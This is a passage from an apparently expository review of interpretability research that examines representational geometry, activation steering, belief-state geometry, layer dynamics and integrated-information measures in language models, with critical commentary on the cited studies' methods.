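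Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each number of characters so far in the line, from 1 to 150. The averages traced a twisting curve, and it took six principal components to capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe could still predict the count from the residual stream after layer 1 with an $R^2$ of 0.985, so a probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model stores the count along one direction. Ten learned features covered the curve in overlapping stretches. One, for example, was active between about 35 and 55 characters. The researchers compare these features to *place cells*, which fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. The stretches get wider as the count grows, much as people and animals judge large numbers less precisely than small ones.

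The model needs a curve because of what it does next, which is to compare the count with the line width. An attention head compares two vectors by multiplying them. If the count $i$ and the width $w$ lay along a straight line, the product would simply grow with both, and nothing would mark the point where they are nearly equal. On a circle, the head can rotate one set of positions before multiplying. If each character corresponds to an angle $\theta$, the result can be

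$$\cos\big(\theta\,(w - i - d)\big)$$

which is largest when exactly $d$ characters remain. This is a simplified version of what the researchers found. In the residual stream, the probe directions for count and width had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After one head's query and key matrices had transformed them, the similarity was close to 1, and it peaked where the count was slightly below the width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

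One such head can't distinguish all the distances, because its output is similar with 5 characters remaining and with 17. Several heads use different offsets, and the sum of their outputs is different for each distance. Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't.

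Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by changing the model's activations. When they removed the dimensions that carry the count in one early layer, the model's loss changed greatly only where the next token was a line break. They also edited the count in a prompt whose last line had reached 42 of 50 characters. The next word, "aluminum", wouldn't fit on that line. Within the six dimensions, they replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for another count, which changed whether the model broke the line.

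The researchers then used their account of the mechanism to build a kind of visual illusion for the model. Attention heads that normally attend to the last line break also attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the prompt without changing the line's length disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. They tried 180 two-character strings, and most left a line break as the top prediction. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly from code, and strings that drew more attention away from the last line break tended to disrupt it more. The researchers would have been unlikely to find this failure if their account of the mechanism were wrong.

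The team first tried to understand the task with probes and patching alone, but made little progress because they didn't know which quantities to look for. They could fit a curve only after the learned features led them to the character count and the line width. Character counts are also unusually easy to study because researchers can vary them at will and know the correct value for every token.

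### Separability during reasoning

Chun and colleagues used capacity to track information as a model reasons in writing. They gave Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, an open model from Mistral, 256 nested expressions like "(True and False) or (True xor True)" but longer, each with 31 operations to solve in order. The model got 99.2% of the final answers right when it wrote out the steps and 59% when it had to answer immediately.

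At fixed points in the written solution, Chun and colleagues measured capacity, or how easily the activations could be separated by each intermediate answer. The capacity for an answer rose sharply just before the model wrote it, fell almost to its baseline, and rose again, by less, when a later step needed that answer. Yet trained probes could still read the answer with over 90% accuracy during the next two steps. They conclude that the model retains old answers but keeps only the ones it is currently working with in an easy-to-use form.

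The same pattern appeared in two other models, and in a task where the model decided from a paragraph whether an applicant met a list of criteria. The second rise remained when the researchers had the model write asterisks where it would have repeated the earlier answers, which suggests that the rise did not only reflect the model preparing to write them again.

This experiment changed the text, though, rather than editing the activations. It shows when the information is easy to separate, but nobody has yet reduced the separability directly to see whether the next step fails. Chun and colleagues also report that the participation ratio stayed around ten throughout, and argue that the model saves space in the residual stream this way. The ratio is hard to interpret because all 256 activations came from the same formatting token in the same template, where little besides the truth values could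 vary.

### Steering along a curve

Researchers usually steer a model by adding a fixed vector, which moves the activation in a straight line. This looks wrong if the model stores the quantity being steered on a curve. For example, if the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, the straight line from Monday to Thursday comes within 22% of the radius from the center. At that point, the activation is almost as far from Tuesday and Wednesday as from the other days.

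Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the effects of moving Llama 3.1 8B's activations along a curve and along a straight line. They asked the model questions like "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the activations for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Then they replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along either the curve or the straight line. The model's answer moved from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday along the curve. On the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbors, and in some cases unrelated tokens became more likely than any valid answer near the middle.

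To measure this, they added up how far the steered outputs strayed from a curve fitted to the model's normal outputs.

| Task | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

They also worked backwards from a path of normal outputs, searching for activations that would produce it and checking whether those activations lay along the original curve. For days of the week, the curve accounted for 77% of the variation in the activation path they found, compared with 42% for a straight path. For age, the figures were 47% and 24%.

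The steering result is convincing for these tasks, but the backward test is weaker than it looks. The search used only dimensions from the subspace in which the researchers had fitted the curve, which made a resemblance to that curve more likely. The activations also came from layer 28 of 32, close enough to the output that their arrangement may largely mirror the predictions. In every task, the researchers steered the same quantity that the model gave as its answer, and they knew the order of its values beforehand. Wurgaft and colleagues note that nobody knows yet whether behaviors such as flattery or refusal have a comparable shape.

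In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) show that steering a model's activations in a straight line can change more than the intended property. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions for the next one matched the distribution's mean and spread. With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations for means from 300 to 700 lay along a curve. Steering in a straight line from 300 towards 700 brought the predicted mean to 500 but made the predictions far too spread out. Steering along the curve moved the mean and kept the standard deviation close to 100.

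Activity off the curve isn't necessarily unnatural, however. When the numbers themselves switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the mean of the model's predictions adjusted quickly, but the predictions became more spread out and took about 300 more numbers to narrow again. A wide spread is a sensible response to conflicting evidence. The straight line may not produce the result the experimenter wants because it takes the model into a state similar to this one, which occurs without intervention.

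### Shapes that come from the stimuli or the analysis

Some of these shapes would appear whatever the model was doing. Seven averages, one per day of the week, can span at most six dimensions, and a smooth closed curve can pass through any seven points. More generally, if an experiment varies one thing and holds everything else fixed, the activity will mostly vary with that one thing. Neuroscientists ran into the same problem because many early reports of low-dimensional brain activity came from animals doing simple, repetitive tasks. In a 2019 study, Carsen Stringer and colleagues showed mice 2,800 natural images, recorded about 10,000 cells in the visual cortex, and found that the responses spanned a great many dimensions.

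The analysis itself can also add structure. Maxwell Shinn showed in 2023 that the principal components of smoothly varying data tend to look like oscillations, even when the data contain none. The ripples in Claude's character-counting curve have a similarly general origin, since they also appeared in a simulation where Gurnee and colleagues made 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere attract their neighbors and repel all the others. The evidence that the model counts characters therefore comes from the edited prompts and the "@@" illusion, not from the ripples.

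### A shape predicted before anyone looked

When researchers can choose the layer, the averaging and the projection, they have many chances to find an orderly shape. They have far less freedom if a theory predicts the shape beforehand, because the prediction can turn out to be wrong. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) presents such a prediction for models trained on artificial data.

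Their data came from *hidden Markov models*, processes that move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each move. An ideal predictor that knows the process still has to work out which state it is in, so it keeps a probability for each state. This list of probabilities is the *belief state*. If $\eta$ is the current belief and the matrix $T^{(x)}$ gives the probability of emitting token $x$ while moving from each state to each other state, then on seeing $x$ the belief becomes

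$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so that the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

One of their examples emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. A predictor that starts in the middle, with no idea where in the cycle it is, updates like this:

| Digits seen | Next digit is the 0 | Next digit is the 1 | Next digit is random |
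|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After "10" and after "01", the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it is 0, the digit after that must be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The theory therefore predicts that a model will represent the two situations differently, even though its prediction for the next digit should be the same. A transformer might not do this, because it can look back at the earlier digits when predicting later ones.

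A belief about which of three states a process is in consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For another three-state process, Mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on Mess3's output and used linear regression to map the activations in its 64-dimensional final residual stream onto the correct beliefs. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal.

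The regression was fitted to the correct beliefs, so it could conceivably have produced the fractal even if the model's activity didn't contain it. To check, the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which sequence, and the regression then placed every point in the middle of the triangle. The fractal also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and applied it to the rest.

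In a process with 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same next-token prediction, distances between the model's representations matched distances between beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The match with beliefs appeared only when the researchers joined the activations of all layers. The theory doesn't specify which layer should contain it, so they had somewhat more freedom in choosing where to look.

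*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tested a later prediction without regression. The researchers combined five independent three-state processes into a single stream of tokens and trained a transformer on it. A model could keep a probability for every combination of states, which takes $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, or follow each process separately, which takes $5 \times (3 - 1) = 10$. It took 11 principal components to capture 95% of the variance in the trained transformer's activations, compared with the 135 it would have taken if the model had tracked every combination. When the researchers replaced some tokens at random, so that following the processes separately lost useful information, the model still used about ten dimensions early in training and more only later.

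### Does the network use the predicted shape?

Neither study edited the beliefs to see whether the predictions changed. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, did this with the original Mess3 network, and found that the answer depends on how one fits the regression. Along each principal component, the regression gives a weight of

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

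where cov is the component's covariance with the belief, $\sigma^2$ its variance, $n$ the number of examples and $\lambda$ a penalty on large weights. Plain regression has $\lambda = 0$. A component with a covariance of 1 and a variance of 10 then gets a weight of 0.1, while a nearly silent one with a covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001 gets a weight of 10. With $\lambda/n = 0.1$, the first weight hardly changes and the second falls to 0.01.

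Plain regression decoded the beliefs about 40 times more accurately than regression with a penalty, but moving the activations along the directions it found barely affected the network's output. Edits along the directions found with the penalty changed the predictions almost exactly as the theory requires, with an error about 110 times smaller than that of plain regression's edits. So the network does use its representation of beliefs. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty by how well the edits worked, and choosing by decoding accuracy alone would have led to the wrong directions. They found a similar contrast when editing people's birth years in Llama 2 7B, where edits along the plain probe's direction had no more effect than leaving the model alone.

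### From artificial processes to ordinary text

The processes Shai and colleagues studied in 2024 had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For natural language, a full belief state would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, and nobody can compute the correct one. Researchers therefore can't yet predict the shape for ordinary text as they could for Mess3. Pretrained language models may also separate variables less cleanly. *Transformers learn factored representations* reports roughly perpendicular subspaces for separate processes, but *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) describes subspaces in pretrained models that overlap and share information.

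One way around the problem is to hide a known process in realistic text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) steered Google's Gemma 2 2B along one of eight unrelated feature directions at every token as it wrote 400,000 short documents. The directions were assigned positions on a ring, and the active direction usually stayed the same but sometimes moved to one of its two neighbors. A new 110-million-parameter model was then trained on the text alone. A probe on its activations identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew the whole process.

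Most of that success came from recognising the current direction. A second model, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached 52% on the same documents. The first model's average activations for the eight states formed a ring in the right order, but this didn't show that the model had arranged the states in a ring. Its activations still carried traces of the previous state, which was always a neighbor, so averaging pulled each state towards its neighbors. When Jerpelea used only the part of each document before the first change, the ring disappeared from the leading components.

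A targeted search then found a plane in which the averages did follow a circle. The circle explained 38% of their variance, but the same fit explains 29% on average across all orders of the eight states. Still, the true order fit best of all 2,520 possible orders, which would rarely happen by chance, and it did not stand out in the control models. Jerpelea ran no interventions, so it is unknown whether the model uses this weak ring.

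In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma 2 9B, a model of ordinary text. He grouped its sparse autoencoder features and looked for groups whose joint activity filled a triangle or a tetrahedron, as beliefs about three or four hidden states would. Features that merely respond to different kinds of context can also fill such a shape, so to rule that out he tested whether the position inside the shape predicted the next token better than the best single feature did.

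Five of 13 candidate groups passed at least one version of this test. According to the results table, none of the three random groups did, although the table's caption refers to one that passed. Three random groups make for a weak comparison, because all three would fail about 23% of the time even if random groups passed as often as the candidates. One candidate, which apparently represents grammatical person (first, second or third), also had the highest steering score, at 0.419 against 0.150 to 0.358 for the random groups. But it passed the prediction test only near the corners of its triangle, where one state is almost certain, and failed in the interior, where a real mixture of beliefs should matter most.

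## Can measures of brain dynamics and integration be applied to a transformer?

The ring of activity in a mouse's head direction cells persists during REM sleep, but its shape doesn't explain why. To find out, neuroscientists treat the circuit as a *dynamical system*, which consists of a state and a rule that turns each state into the next. This approach suits brains because nerve cells feed back onto one another. It also suits *recurrent* neural networks, which repeatedly apply one rule to their previous state and any new input.

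### Where the activity of a recurrent network settles

Even a modest recurrent network has a rule too complicated to understand by reading it. In 2013, David Sussillo and Omri Barak described what became a standard way around this. They had a computer search for *fixed points*, states that the rule leaves unchanged, and then studied what happens nearby. Close to a fixed point the rule is almost linear, so a small displacement $\delta_t$ changes according to

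$$\delta_{t+1} \approx J\,\delta_t$$

The matrix $J$, called the *Jacobian*, describes how a slight change in each unit affects the next value of every unit. Its *eigenvalues* are the factors by which displacements in certain directions grow or shrink at each step. If all the eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in magnitude, the fixed point is stable and the activity returns to it after a small displacement. If any is larger than 1 in magnitude, some displacements grow and the point is unstable.

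A network with a single unit can show how stability produces memory. Its update rule is $x \to \tanh(wx)$, where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Zero is a fixed point for every $w$. With only one unit, the Jacobian is just the slope of the rule, which is $w$ at zero. For $w$ between 0 and 1, zero is stable. With $w = 0.5$, a unit pushed to 0.1 goes to 0.05, 0.025 and 0.012, so the effect of the push soon fades. With $w = 0.95$, the effect takes about 14 steps to fall by half.

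When $w$ is above 1, zero is unstable. With $w = 2$, the same push grows to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.85, and the unit settles at 0.96. A push to −0.1 takes it to −0.96. The slope at both points is only about 0.17, so they are stable, and the unit's value keeps the sign of the push indefinitely.

Larger networks combine such pieces. Sussillo and Barak trained one to remember three on-off signals and found eight stable points, one for each combination. In 2019, Niru Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues studied recurrent networks that judged whether a review was favorable. They found a line of nearly stable points, along which positive and negative words pushed the state in opposite directions. Both explanations depend on the network applying the same rule many times, because stability describes what happens after many repetitions.

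### Three candidates for time

Brain activity has a natural time dimension, but Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* that a transformer can be said to develop over time in several senses. The sense a researcher chooses determines what counts as a state of the transformer.

| Time axis | One step | State | Is the rule the same at each step? |
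|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | Apply the next layer | The residual streams of all tokens | No, each layer has its own parameters |
| Token positions | Move to the next token, staying in one layer | The vector at that token | No rule leads from one vector to the next |
| Generated text | Produce a token and add it to the text | The text so far | Yes |

If each layer is treated as a time step, Llama 3.1 8B runs for 32 steps and stops. A vector that layer 10 leaves unchanged isn't a fixed point in the usual sense, because layer 11 may change it. Researchers who record only one token's residual stream miss part of the state, because attention brings in information from the other tokens.

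If we treat token positions as time, we can trace a path through the vectors that a layer outputs for "The keys to the cabinet". This path has a shape, but the model doesn't compute each point from the earlier ones. For example, it computes the layer-10 vector at "cabinet" from the layer-9 vectors of every token up to and including "cabinet", not from the layer-10 vector at "the".

The loop through generated text is feedback, because the model reads what it has written and applies the same parameters again. However, the state grows with every token, and the result of each step's computation has to pass through the choice of a single token. (Models usually store the keys and values of earlier tokens, but these could be recomputed from the text.) Similarly, *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes that the model reactivates directions representing emotions at each step of generation instead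 of sustaining them through recurrent activity. Tokens are also discrete, so we can't change the text by the tiny amounts needed to compute a Jacobian.

### Layers as time

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, followed the residual stream through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded it at the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia passages, before every attention and MLP block, which gives 64 steps. The correlation between a unit's values at neighboring steps was above 0.8 even in the earliest layers. When they plotted each unit's value against its rate of change, the path made 10.7 turns on average, compared with about zero when they shuffled the steps. They liken this to unstable periodic orbits, which are loops that a system follows for a while before leaving.

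The correlations are largely to be expected, because each layer only adds to a running sum. The turns are weak evidence of orbits, because any value that repeatedly rises and falls will turn in such a plot. It moves right while its rate of change is positive and left while that rate is negative.

Fernando and Guitchounts also tested whether the stream returns to its usual path after a disturbance. At five depths, they replaced it with points from a plane spanned by two principal components. It recovered best after replacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, but often stayed far from that path after replacements at layers 0 and 31. This differs from the paper's abstract, which places the recovery in the lower layers. The replacement discards every other dimension, and with them most of the stream's information about the prompt, so a return may show only that later layers add much the same thing whatever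 they receive. The researchers suggest gentler tests, such as adding noise or swapping in activations from another text.

Fernando and Guitchounts's follow-up, *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026), is closer to the neuroscientists' method. It computed the Jacobian of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, and in OLMo before training. About 98% of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs, which means that the layers rotate displacements as well as stretch them. A random matrix of that size would have about 99% of its eigenvalues in such pairs, so the high proportion isn't a sign of anything learned.

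Eigenvalues are also less useful with so few steps. Consider

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix [[0.5, 10], [0, 0.5]] has two eigenvalues of 0.5, so applying it repeatedly shrinks any displacement toward zero. But a single step turns (0, 1) into (10, 0.5), which is about ten times as long. A matrix that can do this is *non-normal*. The shrinking dominates in a recurrent network that runs for thousands of steps, but the temporary growth may matter more in a transformer with 32 different layers.

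Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians of all the layers together and computed the *effective rank* of the product, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a small change to the first layer's input noticeably affects the last layer's output. In Llama it was about 7 out of 4,096. In OLMo it fell from 326 before training to 42 after, so training produced much of the narrowing. When they removed the non-normal part of each Jacobian but kept its eigenvalues, Llama's effective rank rose to 45.

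They interpret this as a limit on how many independent features can get from the model's input to its output, but the calculation doesn't support a conclusion that broad. They computed each Jacobian for a single token in isolation, so attention had no other tokens to draw on. At "cabinet", the calculation therefore leaves out everything the model would retrieve from "keys". The figure describes how small changes survive within one token's stream, which is still useful to anyone who plans to steer a model by editing an early layer.

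*Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) uses a simpler method, fitting a single linear rule to the layer-to-layer changes for each topic. It cites evidence that a linear map almost perfectly predicts each layer's representations from those of the previous layer. If one rule described many layers, stability would regain some of its meaning. But the running sum again accounts for part of the fit, so each layer's changes are harder to predict than the totals.

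### Words as time

We can also study dynamics by measuring how sharply a layer's path bends from word to word. If $x_t$ is the vector at word $t$, the step to the next word is $v_t = x_{t+1} - x_t$, and the bend is the angle between $v_t$ and $v_{t+1}$. A straight path has an angle of 0°. Unrelated vectors give about 120° instead of 90°, because each step starts where the previous one ended.

In 2023, Eghbal Hosseini and Evelina Fedorenko found that language models straighten these paths. According to *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026), the bending in that study was near the chance level in early layers and lowest in the middle layers, particularly for predictable text. The 2026 paper found that recent bending predicts how uncertain the model is about the next token, and that this relationship develops during training. In *Context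 Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026), Hosseini, Li and colleagues found that more context made the paths of Gemma 2 models straighter in ordinary text and in walks through a simulated grid, and that the models' predictions improved at the same time. This didn't hold for every kind of task that a model can learn from its prompt.

The proposed explanation is that a straight path makes the next state easy to predict by extending the line. These correlations don't show that a model does this, and predictable text might simply change more smoothly. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) also measures how much a single word's path bends through the layers. That path can be straight even when the sentence's path from word to word bends sharply, so a report that a model's "trajectory" is straight means little unless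 it specifies whether words or layers are the time axis.

Neuroscientists also measure how long the effect of earlier input lasts. When they scramble the early part of a story, sensory areas soon respond to the later, unchanged part as usual, while higher areas take longer to recover. *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (Chien, Zhang and Honey, 2020) adapted this method to an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network that was common in language processing before transformers. An LSTM carries a vector from word to word and learns what to keep in it.

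The test used 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina*, each joined in the middle by ", and". The network read the second half of each sentence after either the real first half or an unrelated passage. Any difference in a unit's activity during the second half must come from the earlier context. A unit's timescale is the time this difference takes to fall by half. Of 635 units in the upper layer, about 70% had timescales under three words and about 13% had timescales over seven. A unit known to track sentence structure was in the slow group, with a timescale of about seven words, while units that track singular and plural had timescales of about three. Timescales measured on Wikipedia text were similar, with a correlation of 0.82.

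Some slow units had strong connections to the rest of the network, and others mainly accumulated context. Disabling each group harmed predictions at different places in a sentence, so the mapping picked out units with different functions. The mapping also depended on punctuation, and when the first half of a sentence ended in a full stop, it had hardly any effect on most units.

Researchers can run the same comparison on a transformer, but they would have to interpret the result differently. An LSTM can respond to an earlier word only if its units have carried the information through every word in between, whereas a transformer's attention head can retrieve that information directly. A transformer unit could therefore respond the same way in both contexts for ten words and then very differently at the verb, much as Chun and colleagues saw intermediate answers become easy to separate again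 when a later step needed them. Fitting a single decay curve to such a unit would assign it a short timescale even though it depends on distant context.

### Models that repeat their layers

Some transformers do apply the same layers repeatedly, and for them the neuroscientists' method works as intended. With $e$ for the input text and $h_k$ for the state after $k$ repetitions, the rule is

$$h_{k+1} = f(h_k, e)$$

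and a fixed point is a state that further repetitions wouldn't change. In 2019, Shaojie Bai and colleagues built language models that solve for this point directly instead of repeating the layers until they get there. In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a model of 3.5 billion parameters that repeats a block of layers as many times as the user chooses. For many tokens the state settled at a point, but for others it circled or kept drifting in one direction. Here, unlike in Llama, a circling state could be a true orbit, because the rule stays the same.

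### Integrated information

The measures so far track how a system's state changes. Others assign the whole system a single number for how much its parts work as a unit. The best known is *integrated information*, Φ, from *integrated information theory*, which Giulio Tononi proposed as a theory of consciousness. The theory is highly controversial, and in 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling it pseudoscience. But Φ can be considered separately from the theory's claim about experience.

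Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, define integrated information as the information specified by a whole that can't be reduced to that specified by its parts. To compute it, one starts with a table of how likely each state of the system is to lead to each other state. One then calculates how much the current state determines about the system's own past and future, and repeats the calculation with connections cut to divide the system into parts. The system's integrated information is the difference made by the cut that changes the result least. If some cut changes nothing, the value is zero and the system isn't integrated.

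If two on-off units, A and B, each copy the other's last state, cutting the connection from A to B makes B's next state unpredictable, and cutting the connection from B to A does the same to A. The pair is integrated because every cut makes a difference. If B copies A but A receives nothing from B, a cut from B to A makes no difference because there is no connection to remove, so the pair's integration is zero.

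The same cut works on any strictly feed-forward system, since nothing goes from its later parts back to its earlier ones. A transformer is strictly feed-forward during a single pass, because information moves only from lower to higher layers and from earlier to later tokens. Its diagram would therefore get zero. This argument no longer applies if the diagram includes the loop through generated text, which adds feedback.

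But Tononi and Christof Koch argue in *Consciousness* (2014) that the theory has to be applied to a computer's physical parts, such as its transistors, rather than to a diagram of its program. They compare this to a simulated star, which doesn't bend space around the computer running the simulation. They suspected that a computer would break down into many small systems with low Φ. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) works through a small case in which a computer of 117 units exactly simulates a system of four units, taking eight updates for each simulated step. The four-unit system is a single integrated whole, but the computer as a whole has a Φ of zero and splits into 24 small systems. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) summarizes this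 case.

The computer's own structure stayed simple and changed little when it simulated a different system. If this holds for real hardware, Φ would describe the chip and would hardly change whether the chip ran a language model or a spreadsheet. The same model could also get a different value on *neuromorphic* hardware, which is built more like a nervous system. Φ is therefore unsuitable for describing a model's internal structure, whether or not the theory is correct.

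### Estimates of Φ from a model's activations

In *Can "Consciousness" Be Observed from Large Language Model (LLM) Internal States?*, Li (2025) computed Φ from activations. Li had four open models read people's answers to questions about what someone else believes or means, and treated successive tokens as time steps. The table of transitions for $n$ on-off units has $2^n \times 2^n$ entries, so four units need 256 entries and 20 need about a trillion. Li therefore compressed the thousands of activation dimensions to four and set each to 1 if it was above its average and 0 otherwise.

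Li tested whether good answers produced higher values than poor ones, as they should if understanding other people requires more integration, and found no statistically significant evidence that they did. We can infer little about the models from this null result, because the four units are summaries made by the analysis and don't physically affect one another. Li accepts that the network is hypothetical and that a positive result wouldn't have shown the representations to be conscious.

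A more careful reduction wouldn't solve the problem. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes three systems from the literature on integrated information theory with the same function and overall dynamics but different values of Φ. If such systems are possible, no recording of activity can determine Φ without knowledge of the causal connections. Some substitutes for Φ take less computation, but Marshall and colleagues write that nobody has systematically validated them against the exact value, so they can't be used to test the theory.

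*Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs* (2026) rewards a model during training for a score inspired by integrated information theory. To reduce computation, the score measures how specific a token's causes and effects are but leaves out integration, which is whether the whole is more than its parts.

For patients who can't respond, neuroscientists use a more practical test. They stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex the electrical response is. Marshall and colleagues count the test's success at distinguishing conscious from unconscious states as support for the theory. Injecting a pulse into a transformer's activations is easy, but within one forward pass the effect can only travel to later layers, at the same token or later ones. In a brain, much of the response consists of signals passing back and forth between areas.

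### Synergy between attention heads

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues measured a related property, *synergy*, which is information that two sources carry together but neither carries alone. The light and the tone from the example of mixed selectivity have it, because neither signal on its own reveals anything about whether the animal should respond. *Redundancy* is information that both sources carry. What sources $A$ and $B$ reveal about a target $Y$ then divides into four parts:

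$$I(A, B; Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_A + \text{Un}_B + \text{Syn}$$

where $\text{Un}_A$ and $\text{Un}_B$ are the parts unique to each source. Only three quantities can be measured, namely the information in $A$, in $B$ and in both, so one needs a further definition to find all four.

The researchers recorded the attention heads of several open models while each model wrote 100-token answers to prompts ranging from grammar to social reasoning. They reduced each head's output vector to its length, giving one number per token. For every pair of heads, they then estimated how much information the pair's current values carried about its next values, and how much of that information was persistently synergistic or redundant. Heads in the middle layers had the most synergy relative to redundancy. Earlier work had found a similar arrangement in the human brain, with redundancy in sensory and motor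 areas and synergy in areas linked to complex thought.

The pattern was absent at the start of Pythia-1b's training and developed gradually. Disabling heads in order of synergy changed the models' outputs more than disabling them at random, and adding noise to the most synergistic quarter lowered mathematics scores more. In a small mathematics model, reinforcement learning worked better when it updated only the more synergistic half of the heads than when it updated a random half. Ordinary fine-tuning on worked examples showed no such difference.

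These interventions show that the selected heads matter, but perhaps because of their position in the model rather than their synergy. Synergy is concentrated in the middle layers, so removing synergistic heads mostly removes middle-layer heads, while a random selection includes many from the early and late layers. Comparing high- and low-synergy heads from the same layers would separate the effect of synergy from that of position.

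The definition of redundancy is another concern. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) reports that the study set redundancy to the smaller of the two sources' information, and warns that this rule may not suit data that don't follow a normal distribution. Rosas co-wrote both papers. The rule gives sensible results in the first two cases below, but not in the third.

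| Case | A alone | B alone | Both | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are copies, and the target is their shared value | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| The target is on if exactly one of A and B is on | 0 | 0 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| A and B are independent, each repeats its last value, and the target is both next values | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In the third case the sources share nothing and never interact, yet the rule assigns them a bit of synergy. The problem remains when the rule is extended to both time steps, as it is in a measure of persistent synergy. Some of the synergy in the middle layers could therefore come from heads that are steady and independent of each other.

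The measure also misses some cooperation. A head that signals singular and plural with outputs of equal length in opposite directions looks constant when only their length is measured. Riedl and Rosas add that the result covers only pairs. If an answer depends on whether an odd number of three heads are active, knowing the activity of any two gives no information about the answer, so pairwise synergy is zero. They note that a full decomposition is impractical for six or more sources.

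The measure Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues use differs from Φ, the quantity integrated information theory defines, despite the similar name. They average statistics over pairs in normal operation, whereas Φ depends on the weakest cut through a whole physical system and on what each part would do in states that may never occur. Their synergy result is better judged as a claim about how the work is distributed across layers.

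### Pushing a loop and letting go

The loop through text allows a direct test of whether a disturbance lasts. In *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) borrowed a theory from psychiatry in which symptoms sustain each other. For example, guilt may cause low mood, which causes hopelessness, which makes the guilt worse. They trained a sparse autoencoder with labeled sentences so that 12 of its features matched symptoms of depression or mania, such as guilt and grandiosity.

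Each of twelve open models then answered the same 30 questions about these symptoms in each of 50 rounds. When answering a question, the model saw only the other 29 questions with their answers from the previous round, so it couldn't copy its last answer. The researchers steered the model along one symptom's direction for the first 25 rounds and then stopped. In Qwen3-32B, steering one symptom of depression activated the others, and many stayed active after the steering ended. The manic symptoms formed a second group of this kind. The effects were more persistent in larger models.

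The researchers used the activity over the rounds to infer a network of which symptoms influence which others one round later. Neuroscientists infer networks from brain recordings in a similar way, but they usually can't switch on one part at a time. Most of the links lay within the two groups and formed cycles. These cycles are much like the single unit with $w = 2$, which settles at one of two values depending on the direction of a push and stays there.

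However, only the text carries over from one round to the next, so after the steering stops, the model is reading 29 gloomy answers and writing a thirtieth to match. Lee and colleagues consider whether the model is just keeping the text coherent or playing a character, and argue that such explanations either fit the data less well or are compatible with their own. One could check by giving an unsteered model gloomy answers written by a person. If the gloom lasted equally well, steering would be only one way to start it.

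The inferred links between symptoms are also less certain than the persistence. A gloomy tone in the answers could activate guilt, low mood and pessimism in the next round, and an analysis that tracks only the 12 symptoms could make it look as if the symptoms cause one another. Steering guilt also changes the tone, so the interventions don't fully separate the effect of guilt from the effect of tone.

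## Do language models have specialised networks like those of the brain?

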